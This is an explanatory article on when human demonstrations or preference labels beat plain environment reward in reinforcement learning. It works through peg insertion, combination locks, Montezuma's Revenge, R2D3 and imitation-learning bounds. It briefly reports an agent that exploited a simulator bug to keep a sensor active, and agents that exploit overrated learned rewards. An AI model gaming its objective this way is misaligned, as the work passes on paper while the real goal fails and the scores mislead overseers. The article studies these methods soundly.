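# Predicting which tasks gain from human demonstrations or preferences over plain environment reward

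## What is being compared, and what counts as a gain?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number that rates the outcome, and the training procedure makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Agents have learned board games, video games and robot skills this way without seeing a person do the task. On other tasks the same procedure makes no progress for a very long time, so engineers bring in people to demonstrate the task or judge the agent's attempts. Human time is expensive, so it would help to know beforehand which tasks benefit enough to justify using it.

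### A peg and a hole

In one robotics task, an arm must push a peg into a hole. Several times a second, the controller reads the *state* (joint angles and speeds, forces, and the positions of the peg and hole) and picks an *action*, a velocity for each joint. The *policy*, usually a neural network, maps states to actions, and an *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) simulated this task in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, with about six actions a second and episodes of at most five seconds. In the simpler of their two reward schemes, the arm earned 10 when the peg came within a small tolerance of its goal in the hole, which also ended the episode, and 0 at every other moment.

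The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return. If the reward is 10 for inserting the peg and 0 otherwise, a policy that inserts it in 40% of episodes has an expected return of 4. Many algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives, so a quick insertion counts for more than a slow one.

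The *native reward* is the reward that comes with the task, such as the score of a video game, a pass from an automatic checker, or the 10 a robot receives for putting a peg in its hole. The peg reward is *sparse* because it stays at zero except after a long run of correct actions. Engineers can add *reward shaping*, extra reward for intermediate progress such as bringing the peg closer to the hole. On a physical robot, even the native reward takes some human work. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system whose operators first steer the robot through successes and failures for about five minutes. A classifier trained on the resulting camera images then supplies the reward. A robot that trains "without human data" may therefore have used a little, so a fair comparison gives both sides the same help.

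### What people can supply

A *demonstration* is a recording of a human attempting the task, including the observations and actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual argument for demonstrations, which is that showing a robot what to do can be easier or safer than writing the goal down as a reward or letting the robot explore freely. For their physical robot, Vecerik and colleagues had a person move one arm by hand while a second arm did the task, so that the person's grip never disturbed the arm being recorded. A hundred demonstrations of about five seconds each took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time per task. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) notes that demonstrations can also come from a planner or from an agent that has already learned the task, so not every demonstration dataset contains human behaviour.

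*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to turn demonstrations into a policy, without any reward. It trains a network to make the demonstrator's action more probable in each recorded state, by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. If the demonstrator fumbles the peg, the clone will too, and small errors can carry the arm into positions that no demonstration covers. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) treats the quality of the demonstrations as an upper bound on such a policy. To exceed that bound, the agent needs a criterion to optimise, which requires reintroducing a reward.

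A *preference label* is a judgement of which of two pieces of behaviour is better. People can often judge behaviour they could not demonstrate themselves. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give the example of simulated bodies with many joints and no human shape, which are awkward for a person to control but easier to watch. In the method of Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, an annotator sees two clips of about 1.7 seconds and marks one as better or both as equal. Each answer contains little information, and the same researchers estimate a yield of a few hundred bits per hour of human time. In most of their runs, a script that read the game score replaced the annotator.

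A *reward model* is a network trained on preference labels to predict a reward that the agent then maximises. Ibarz and colleagues add up the model's predicted rewards over each clip, giving totals R(A) and R(B), and convert them into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose a clip of the peg touching the rim of the hole has a total of 2, and a clip of the peg waving in the air has a total of 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded labels. Researchers still grade the finished agent by the native reward where one exists, and the agent can score poorly if it has found behaviour to which the model gives too high a reward.

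### Five training set-ups

These ingredients combine into the five set-ups that studies compare.

| Set-up | Native reward in training? | Human data | On the peg task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Yes | None | The arm tries motions until the peg happens to go in, then builds on that |
| Imitation only | No | Demonstrations | The arm copies recorded insertions |
| Reward plus demonstrations | Yes | Demonstrations | The arm starts from recorded insertions and improves with practice |
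| Preferences only | No | Preference labels | The arm practises for a reward model built from comparisons of its own attempts |
| Preferences plus demonstrations | No | Both | The arm copies insertions first, then practises for the reward model |

Reward plus demonstrations covers several kinds of methods. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) sorts them by how they use the recorded data. Some add it to the memory of past steps from which the agent learns, some use it to train the network before practice begins, and others keep a separately trained policy to suggest actions. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) cites AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated expert moves and then improved by playing against itself, as an example of a head start from demonstrations. HIL-SERL also lets an operator take over the robot during training.

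Names for these set-ups are less consistent in the literature than in the table, so a study's title alone is seldom enough to tell which set-up it used. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) criticizes the interchangeable use of "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstrations" for different methods. It reserves "learning from demonstrations" for methods that derive a reward from recorded states, whereas *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term for methods that still collect the task's own reward.

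### Measuring the gain

The *gain* from human data is the return of an agent trained with it, minus the return of an agent from reward-only training, at the same budget:

gain(B) = J(with human data, B) − J(reward only, B)

J is the expected native return after training, and the budget B covers environment steps, computing and human hours. Measuring the gain as a difference in J is safer than using a ratio, because reward-only training often scores zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. Comparing the difference on a robot task with the difference on a video game requires a common scale, such as the success rate.

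A gain can take three forms, for which Narvekar and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both supply names. One is a better start, or *jumpstart*: the arm can already insert some pegs before it has practised at all. Another is a shorter *time to threshold*, meaning fewer steps to reach a given score. The last is higher *asymptotic performance*, a better score after learning has levelled off. A method can deliver the first two and none of the third, as in these invented learning curves for the peg task, where the highest possible return is 10:

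| Environment steps | Reward only | Reward plus demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 10 million | 6.0 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 million | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.0 |

At one million steps the demonstrations look indispensable, and at one hundred million they look not worth the afternoon they took. Both conclusions are correct for their budgets. The last figure could have been negative if the demonstrators had used a clumsy grip that the agent never unlearned. Which row matters depends on the equipment. At six actions a second, a single physical robot needs about 46 hours for one million steps and more than six months for one hundred million, whereas a simulator can run many copies of the arm at once. Demonstrations for the same peg-and-hole task may therefore be worth collecting on a physical robot but not in simulation.

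Counting human hours takes the same care. When an agent carries over knowledge from an earlier task, Narvekar and colleagues distinguish between ignoring the earlier training time and adding it to the learning curve. The time spent giving demonstrations can likewise be ignored or counted. Fifteen minutes of demonstrations at six steps a second is 5,400 steps, which is negligible in a run of a million. But in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed only eight minutes to train a robot to insert a plug, and fifteen minutes of demonstrations would be nearly twice that. Preference labels take even longer. At the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, their full set of 6,800 takes about nine hours.

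### What a prediction may use

Predicting the gain in advance means stating it before the full training run. A forecaster may use facts about the task, such as episode length and when reward arrives, a sample of demonstrations with their scores, and a short pilot run, such as an hour of random motion with a count of how often the peg goes in. The forecaster may not use the result of a full run, with or without human data. This rule is easy to break. For example, Ibarz and colleagues chose three of their nine games for exploration difficulty, because agents without demonstrations do badly at them. That is a sensible way to pick test cases, but it would be circular as a prediction, since someone had to train those agents first.

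Researchers most often propose three properties as predictors. *Exploration difficulty* is the number of attempts an untaught agent needs before it finds behaviour worth reinforcing. It might matter because a demonstration supplies that behaviour at once. *Reward density* is how often the environment's own reward registers progress. It might matter because frequent reward lets an agent improve in small steps without seeing a demonstration of the whole task. *Demonstrator competence* is how well the demonstrator scores compared with what the agent reaches without help. It might matter because copying a weak demonstrator can keep an agent below the score it would have reached alone.

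Exploration difficulty and reward density overlap, but a dense reward does not guarantee easy exploration. Vecerik and colleagues first rewarded the arm just for being close to the goal, and it soon settled against the outside of the socket without exploring around the opening. Later work has tried to measure exploration difficulty directly, for instance with the effective horizon, which is how far ahead an agent must search.

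### Why many studies leave the gain unmeasured

Testing these predictors requires studies with a reward-only arm, and there are fewer of those than the size of the literature suggests. Many researchers want to show that a new way of using human data beats older ways, so they compare it with those instead. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* reports twelve separately trained skills. On memory card insertion, its method, HIL-SERL, succeeded every time and an imitation method succeeded 29% of the time, but both used human demonstrations and corrections. Only three of the twelve skills have a reward-only arm, and that arm scored 0% on all three. This suggests that human input helps a lot when training lasts an hour or two, but it doesn't show which of the three tasks needed that input most.

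Liu and colleagues did not test an agent trained on reward alone. After eight minutes of training on plug insertion, their method succeeded in all 50 trials with one demonstration, while an older method given twenty demonstrations succeeded in none. This is strong evidence about how to use a demonstration, but little evidence about whether the task required one. Ibarz and colleagues withheld the game score because they wanted agents that could learn without it, so their main experiments measure what demonstrations add to preferences.

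Even a study with a reward-only arm may not show which tasks gain most. Bhatt and colleagues include one, but they left out the one combination of task and robot on which reward-only training failed to learn within a million steps, which was probably the case with the most to gain. They also rescale the results so that the best method on each task scores 1, whether it improved on reward-only training by a little or a lot. This works for ranking methods, but it removes the differences in gain between tasks. Their demonstrations also came from a trained agent rather than from humans.

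Direct comparisons exist for peg insertion. In *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020), a physical robot arm lost one point for every step when the peg was neither in the hole nor held above it. The reward-only agent never found the hole, which the paper attributes to the long horizon and sparse reward. Vecerik and colleagues compared reward-only training, imitation alone, and reward plus demonstrations on the same four simulated insertion tasks, then repeated the two reinforcement learning methods with a carefully tuned shaped reward. Imitation alone did poorly on every task. With the shaped reward, reward-only training solved all four tasks, but the agents with demonstrations still performed better and learned more reliably.

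## Why can a few demonstrations replace a vast amount of exploration?

An arm that never finds the hole gets the same reward on every attempt, so training has nothing to reinforce. Theorists study this problem with a simplified task called the *combination lock*. The agent must choose T actions in a row, each from A options, and only one sequence opens the lock. Opening it earns a reward of 1. A wrong choice ends the attempt with no reward and sends the agent back to the start.

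### Eighty attempts instead of a trillion

With A = 4 choices per step and T = 20 steps, an agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 4^20 attempts, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator running a thousand attempts a second would take about 35 years to produce one success, and adding one more step to the combination would increase that to about 140 years.

Now suppose someone has recorded a correct attempt. Training can place the agent at the last step of the recording, where a single right action earns the reward. Guessing among four options takes about four tries. Once the agent has learned the last action, training starts it one step earlier, where it again has only one new action to find. Twenty stages of about four tries each come to 80 attempts. In general, with A options at each of T steps, the number of attempts drops from A^T to A × T.

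In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) measured this effect on a lock with two options per step. Training time grew exponentially with the length of the lock when every episode began at the first step, but only quadratically when episodes began at states from a demonstration. The growth was quadratic because a longer lock has more stages and each attempt takes longer.

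This arithmetic depends on several assumptions. It must be possible to reset the environment to any recorded state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot. The recording must be correct, because the agent can't succeed if it starts from a state that follows a fatal mistake. The lock's combination must stay the same. The agent must also learn from a single success and remember the later steps while it works on the earlier ones, but a neural network usually needs many successes and can forget.

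If all this held, replaying the twenty recorded actions would open the lock immediately, and no training would be needed. Training is worthwhile when the task varies between attempts, actions have slightly unpredictable effects, or the demonstrator's method is not the best one.

How often the environment gives a reward matters as much as the length of the task. If the lock gave a small reward after every fifth correct action, random play would need about 4^5 = 1,024 attempts for each of the four stretches, or 4,096 total. With a reward after every correct action, it would need about 80, the same as with the demonstration. A demonstration therefore saves the most exploration when the task has a long stretch without reward, and a long task with frequent rewards may gain little.

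### Five ways to use a demonstration

Restarting from recorded states is one of several ways to use a demonstration in training. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (Torrey, 2020) surveys others, which differ in whether they can limit the agent to the demonstrator's level of performance.

One option is to initialise the policy by behaviour cloning and then switch to the native reward. Suppose the clone picks the right action 90% of the time at each step of the lock. It opens the lock in 0.9^20, or 12%, of attempts, so the first reward comes after about eight tries. From then on nothing ties the agent to the demonstrator, so it can become better, but it can also become worse. Many algorithms pair the policy with a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and cloning does not train the critic. When Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues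 (2022) gave a moderately good policy an untrained critic in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, the critic's bad estimates made the policy worse.

Another option is to add the demonstration to the agent's memory of past steps, the *replay buffer*. The recorded last step of the lock shows which action earns the reward, and repeated updates pass that value backwards until the first step has a value too. The agent can still choose better actions than the demonstrator did. However, some methods, such as Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), add a term that pushes the agent towards the demonstrator's actions, which can hold it back. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested DQfD on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQfD did well when all the recorded steps came from a trained agent and failed when half came from random play.

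Start states taken from the demonstration impose no such limit, because the agent maximises its own reward rather than copying actions. But they keep the search close to the demonstrator's route, so the agent may miss a better route that begins quite differently.

Where resets are impossible, a *guide policy* can play the first part of each episode, then hand control to the learner. The guide may be a clone of the demonstrator or a hand-written controller. As the learner improves, the guide hands over earlier, until it plays no part, so the learner can eventually outperform it. A bad guide wastes time. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of one that stands still in a maze, which could make learning slower than random exploration.

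Demonstrations can also shape the reward through a bonus for behaving as the demonstrator did. A large permanent bonus can keep the agent from surpassing the demonstrator, because copying may earn more reward than doing the task better. Fading the bonus out removes this problem, as does using a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) rates how closely state s resembles the demonstration, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted bonuses add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

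### One recording of Montezuma's Revenge

Random play in Montezuma's Revenge earns a reward about once in half a million steps. To reach the first key, the player must get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, over a rolling skull and up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each part, as with the lock.

Salimans and Chen scored 71,500 in one recorded game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Their agent began near the end of the recording, and its start point moved back whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on. The trained agent played from the beginning and scored 74,500. It picked up more diamonds than the demonstrators had, and it used a key that they had not known would reappear after a while.

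Training from one recording still took a lot of computation. The agent trained on about 50 billion frames, roughly 26 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second, using 128 graphics processors for two weeks. Because each run was so large, the researchers could not measure how much results vary between runs.

The result also depends on the game responding the same way every time. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell to 10,000. They could not get the full method to work on Gravitar or Pitfall, two other Atari games where exploration is hard. They suspect those games are harder to make out at the low resolution the agent sees.

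### Handing over from a guide

Uchendu and colleagues, who proposed the guide-policy method Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, also analyse why it works. They start with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise takes a random one. On the lock, every estimate is zero until the first success, so the agent effectively acts at random. With two options at each of H steps, it needs about 2^H attempts to reach that first success.

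With a suitable guide, the same exploration rule needs a number of attempts that grows only as a fixed power of H. The guide must reach the states that the best policy visits, and reach them at most C times less often than the best policy does. It may choose badly once it is there. After N attempts, in a task with S states and A actions, the shortfall from the best return is then at most a constant times

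C · H^(7/3) · (S · A)^(1/3) / N^(1/3)

The formula is too loose to predict how many attempts are needed. With the numbers for the lock (H = 20, A = 4, C = 1, and two states per step, "still in" and "out"), it gives about 80 billion attempts to get within half a point of the best return, ignoring the constant, while the stage-by-stage calculation gave 80. But the formula does show that the number of attempts no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task.

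The method also worked in simulation. In one task, an arm must lift a particular object out of bins of different objects, and it earns a reward only for the right one. The table shows success rates after up to 100,000 steps of practice, or after no practice in the case of behaviour cloning.

| Recorded successes | Behaviour cloning | Recordings in the replay buffer | Cloned policy as guide |
|---|---|---|---|
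| 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| 200 | 16% | 44% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% |

A guide that succeeds 5% of the time was enough to train a learner that succeeds 54% of the time. This fits the theory, in which the guide only has to reach useful states. But none of these agents trained on reward alone, so the table does not show how much the guide helped.

Handing over at random moments worked about as well in the end as moving the handover steadily earlier, but Salimans and Chen found it essential to move the start point gradually. This may be because their game lasts many minutes, while a grasp is over quickly.

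A guide that gets nowhere near the goal does not help. Uchendu and colleagues also ran tests in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through large mazes, with guides trained on recordings of earlier policies. On one maze, the normalised score after practice was 0.1 when the guide was trained on 10,000 recorded steps, 36 with 100,000 and 63 with a million.

### Eight tasks that never start the same way

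Retracing a recording works only if the task begins the same way every time. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight tasks in a simulated 3D world where the colours, shapes and positions of objects change before each episode. In the Baseball task, the agent must find a bat, knock a ball off a tall stand, touch the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to collect a large apple. Only the apple earns a reward. The agent sees the room from its own viewpoint and chooses among 46 actions. Human demonstrators took about 490 frames per attempt.

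Three people recorded 100 demonstrations for each task. The R2D3 agent keeps these in a separate replay buffer and mixes a small share of them into each batch of training data. It learned six of the eight tasks and beat the demonstrators' average on four. R2D2, the same agent without demonstrations, earned no positive reward on any task in at least 10 billion steps. Behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations also learned none of the tasks, so neither the demonstrations nor the practice was enough alone.

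Long before the agent earned any reward, the demonstrations changed where it explored. In Push Blocks, the agent must push a block of the right colour onto a sensor. After 5 billion steps, R2D2 was still wandering the room at random, while R2D3 spent its time in the relevant area and moved the blocks far more often. R2D3 began to learn from the reward only after about 20 billion steps.

R2D3 found a strategy that its demonstrators had not used. In Wall Sensor Stack, the demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor. R2D3 instead found a bug that kept the sensor active after a block had touched it in a precise way.

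### What the recordings must cover

R2D3 learns from a mixture of recorded steps and its own experience. The theory of such mixtures goes by the name of *hybrid reinforcement learning*, and its central idea is *coverage*, meaning how well a dataset includes the states and actions that a good policy would visit. A standard measure is

C = the largest value of p(s, a) / q(s, a)

Here p(s, a) is how often the good policy takes action a in state s at a given step, and q(s, a) is how often that pair appears at that step in the dataset. On the lock, a dataset of correct attempts has C = 1. If half the attempts are random, C is about 2. If all are random, the correct last action appears once in 4^20 attempts, so C is about 1.1 trillion. If that action never appears, C is infinite.

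Song and colleagues analyse an algorithm called Hy-Q, which repeats a simple loop. It acts on its current value estimates, adds the new steps to its data, and refits the estimates to the recorded and new data together. It has no special exploration rule. If the estimates are accurate both on the recordings and on the states the agent now visits, the agent already does at least as well as any policy the recordings cover. If they are inaccurate, the agent has reached somewhere unfamiliar, and the next refit corrects them. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples that Hy-Q needs to come within ε of the best return is at most proportional to

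C² · V² · H³ · d · log(|F|/δ) / ε²

The count includes both recorded and new samples. H is the number of steps per episode, V is the highest possible return, |F| is the number of candidate value functions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The *bilinear rank*, d, is roughly the number of independent ways the value estimates can be wrong. Song and colleagues use a less strict version of C, which compares errors in the value estimates instead of visits.

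This formula grows like A^H only if C or d does, and the guarantee can then fail. Random recordings of the lock make C enormous, and a complicated task may have a very large d. The theorem also requires that the candidate functions include the true values and stay closed under the refitting step, which is hard to verify for a neural network playing a video game. If the recordings cover only a mediocre policy, the theorem guarantees only that policy's return, although the agent may do better.

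The theorem also does not guarantee that a few demonstrations are enough, because it assumes at least as many recorded samples as new ones. Song and colleagues advise giving the two similar weight throughout training, but Gulcehre and colleagues found that the smallest shares of demonstrations they tried worked best. They suspect that larger shares make the agent overfit, which is plausible with only 100 demonstrations per task.

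Practice matters even when coverage is good. Song and colleagues describe a two-step task in which going left leads to room B, where every action gives a reward of 1, and going right leads to room C, where one action gives 1 and the other gives 0. Recordings of an optimal policy that goes left cover everything that policy needs. But both directions have the same best value, so an agent trained only on the recordings may go right and then not know which action to take. Trying either action in room C once would show which one gives the reward. This problem can become severe in larger tasks. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives a lower bound for learning from recordings alone that grows exponentially with H, even when the data cover all the features that describe the task.

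Later work relaxes the requirement of full coverage. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) allows the data to miss some of the good policy's visits and leaves those to exploration. If the recordings of the lock stop after fifteen steps, C is infinite, but the agent has only five actions left to find, which takes about 1,024 random attempts. *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (2024) and *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (2024) similarly divide a task into a part the recordings cover and a part the agent must explore, and analyse each separately. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to turn many existing offline algorithms into hybrid ones by rerunning them on a mixture of old and new data.

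*Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) warns that if the recordings have poor coverage, a method that learns from both recordings and its own attempts may do worse than one that learns only from its own attempts. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) works out when recordings are informative. For tasks with few states, its measure of informativeness depends on how often the recordings include each state and action.

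*Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also cites a proof of a limit on what any hybrid method can achieve. In the worst case, no mixture of exploration and data from a given policy needs fewer samples than the better of two simple strategies: exploring without that policy or collecting data only with it. Recordings can therefore save a vast number of samples compared with a weak explorer but few compared with the best possible one. Song and colleagues accordingly stress that Hy-Q saves computation, since it needs only ordinary regression, while many online methods with similar guarantees require calculations that are impractical for large tasks.

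### Exploring without people

The figure of a trillion attempts on the lock assumes random play. An agent that remembers what it has tried at each step and always heads for an untried action can make at most three wrong choices at each of the twenty steps, so it opens the lock within 61 attempts, without any demonstration. This works only if the agent can tell how far it has got. If a wrong action gave no sign and the attempt ran to its end, an agent with perfect memory would still have hundreds of billions of sequences to try.

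Song and colleagues tested a harder lock, with 100 steps and ten options per step, which random play has a 1 in 10^100 chance of opening. An exploration method called BRIEE solved it without recordings. Hy-Q, which used recordings based on the best policy, needed five to ten times fewer samples than BRIEE, a useful reduction but far smaller than a factor of 10^100. On Montezuma's Revenge, Hy-Q needed less than a tenth as much new experience as Random Network Distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. But the recordings came from an agent already trained with RND, and the comparison did not count the exploration used to train it.

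In a large task an agent rarely sees the same state twice, so designers give it a *novelty bonus*, extra reward for reaching situations unlike those it has seen. The bonus requires no human data, so this is still reward-only training. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on the eight tasks built for R2D3. Its agent earns a bonus when it wrongly predicts what it will see next. The table compares six of the tasks.

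| Task | Reward only (R2D2) | Reward plus demonstrations (R2D3) | Reward only, with novelty bonus (BYOL-Explore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | No positive reward | Above human average | Above human |
| Navigate Cubes | No positive reward | Above human average | Above human |
| Wall Sensor | No positive reward | Above human average | Above human |
| Push Blocks | No positive reward | Learned | Poor |
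| Throw Across | No positive reward | Failed | Above human |
| Remember Sensor | No positive reward | Failed | Poor |

In 2019 these tasks seemed to require human demonstrations. Gulcehre and colleagues had tried two other exploration aids, and neither helped. Three years later, an agent without demonstrations did well on five of the eight tasks, even though it had to learn all of them at once. The agent in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues, 2023) then beat the human score on six, including Push Blocks, using a bonus based on how often it had been in similar situations. It was also the first to reach the end screen of Pitfall, one of the games on which Salimans and Chen's method had failed. Go-Explore and Agent57 have also learned hard Atari games without demonstrations.

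The gain from demonstrations therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task, so forecasters need to specify which exploration method they assume. On Baseball, an agent given 100 demonstrations beats the demonstrators, while R2D2 fails without them. The same demonstrations offer little gain over BYOL-Explore.

Novelty bonuses have their own weaknesses. RND solved Navigate Cubes, which mostly requires moving around, but failed on tasks that require using objects. Random noise can also look new forever. When Saade and colleagues added a strip of random pixels to Montezuma's Revenge, the score of an older novelty method, Never Give Up, fell sharply, but the score of their own method did not.

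R2D3 and BYOL-Explore also trained for far longer than a physical robot could. Each used around ten billion steps or more, which would take the peg-inserting arm over fifty years.

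## How good must the demonstrations be, and how many are needed?

A physical robot cannot practise for fifty years, so it must learn more from demonstrations. Behaviour cloning is the extreme case because the agent does not practise at all. Results on cloning therefore show most clearly how many demonstrations a task needs and how much their quality matters.

### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a car must follow a narrow mountain road for H steps and earns one point for each step it stays on the road. A network trained to copy a careful driver picks a wrong action in one situation out of a thousand. If it labelled photographs with the same error rate and lost one point per error, it would lose 0.1 points on average over 100 photographs. But the car's mistake also changes what it sees next. It drifts towards the verge, where the driver never went, so no recording shows how to steer back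 and the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon H. In the worst case, one mistake forfeits all the remaining reward. If each step has a chance ε of a mistake, the first one comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs the remaining H − t + 1 points. Summed over all steps, the expected loss is at most about

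min(H, ε · H²)

When ε is 0.001, the loss is 0.055 points on a 10-step road and 4.9 points on a 100-step road, so a road ten times as long produces about 89 times the loss.

The loss grows with the square of H only if the car earns reward at every step and cannot recover from a mistake. If the whole drive earned a single point at the end, the loss could not exceed the chance of making any mistake, which is 9.5% for 100 steps and grows at most in proportion to H. On a wide road, the car could recover from mistakes, which would also prevent the squared growth.

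*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduces DAgger, a method that can teach a clone to recover from its mistakes. The clone drives, the demonstrator labels the situations it gets into with the correct action, and the clone trains again on the enlarged dataset. The loss then grows as μ · H, where μ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. μ is small on a wide road but can be as large as H on a cliff edge. The method requires the demonstrator to stay available throughout training.

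### Does a longer task need more recordings?

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given and leaves open how many recordings it takes to reach that rate. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, answered this for tasks with |S| states in which the demonstrator may follow a different rule at each step. After N complete recordings, cloning falls short of a consistent demonstrator by at most about

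|S| · H² / N

With 50 states and 20 steps, getting within one point of the demonstrator's return takes about 20,000 recordings, ignoring constants. With 40 steps it takes 80,000. No other method can do better in the worst case, even one that can query the demonstrator during training. Some states never come up in the training data, and in those the agent doesn't know what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads. If the agent knows exactly how actions change the state, as with a perfect simulator, the number of recordings needed grows with H^1.5 instead of H², where H is the number of steps.

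These results make cloning look hopeless for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for length can disappear. They studied cloning with the usual objective. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

8 · R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here R is the highest possible return, n is the number of recordings, and |Π| is the number of different policies the learner can choose from. H does not appear directly, but R can grow with H if every step adds reward, and |Π| can grow with H if the policy needs a separate rule for each step. The table shows how the shortfall grows with H for a fixed number of recordings.

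| | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per attempt | No growth | H |
| Reward at every step | H | H² |

Rajaraman and colleagues' limit belongs in the bottom right corner, so it does not conflict with the top left. Ross and Bagnell's result describes how much a given error rate reduces performance, not how much data it takes to lower that rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example of H² growth, cloning matches the demonstrator after a single recording.

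Foster and colleagues avoid the penalty by comparing whole attempts instead of single steps. The clone and the demonstrator pass through the same states until the clone first acts differently, so the chance that it ever does is the same whichever of them is acting. A departure lowers the total reward by at most R, and n recordings limit its probability to roughly log|Π| / n, so there is no per-step error to multiply by H.

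For a task with 50 states, four actions, one rule for all steps and a single reward of 1, the formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 after about 5,800 demonstrations (with δ = 5%), whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000. If each of 20 steps needed its own rule, the guarantee would require about 111,000. The formula's constants are too loose for planning data collection, but the comparison shows that task length alone is a poor predictor of how many demonstrations are needed.

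Experiments by Foster and colleagues support this. They cloned trained networks on a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game BeamRider, varying the length of the episodes while keeping total reward on the same scale. The clones' shortfall did not increase with length on either task, but it did on a task of closing nested brackets, where longer strings require a more complicated network to represent what the demonstrator does.

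The clones in these experiments had the same network design as their demonstrators, so an exact copy was possible. A clone can't be given the same design as a person, and if no available policy matches the demonstrator, the penalty for length can return. People are also inconsistent, and when a demonstrator's actions vary at random, the shortfall may shrink only as 1/√n. Halving it then takes four times as many recordings instead of twice.

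### When to use the recorded rewards

*Offline reinforcement learning* (offline RL) learns from the same recordings as cloning, also without practicing the task, but it uses the recorded rewards as well. It estimates how much reward each action will lead to, lowers the estimate for actions that are too rare in the data to judge, and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two. Their measure of data quality, C*, is the coverage coefficient C from the theory of hybrid RL, applied to the optimal policy. It is the largest ratio between the share of its time that this policy spends on a state-action pair and that pair's share of the recorded steps. If the highest possible return is 1, the shortfalls from the optimal return are at most about

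cloning: (C* − 1) · H / 2 + |S| · H / N

offline RL: √(C* · |S| · H / N) + C* · |S| · H / N

Both leave out logarithmic factors. N now counts recorded steps instead of whole recordings, and H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards count under the discount factor γ. If each recording lasts about H steps, |S| · H / N is about |S| divided by the number of recordings, which matches the top left corner of the table above.

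The next table uses 50 states, H = 100 and a million recorded steps. It assumes that the demonstrator visits the same states as the optimal policy but sometimes makes mistakes in them.

| Recorded actions that are optimal | C* | Cloning | Offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| 99.9% | 1.001 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.076 |
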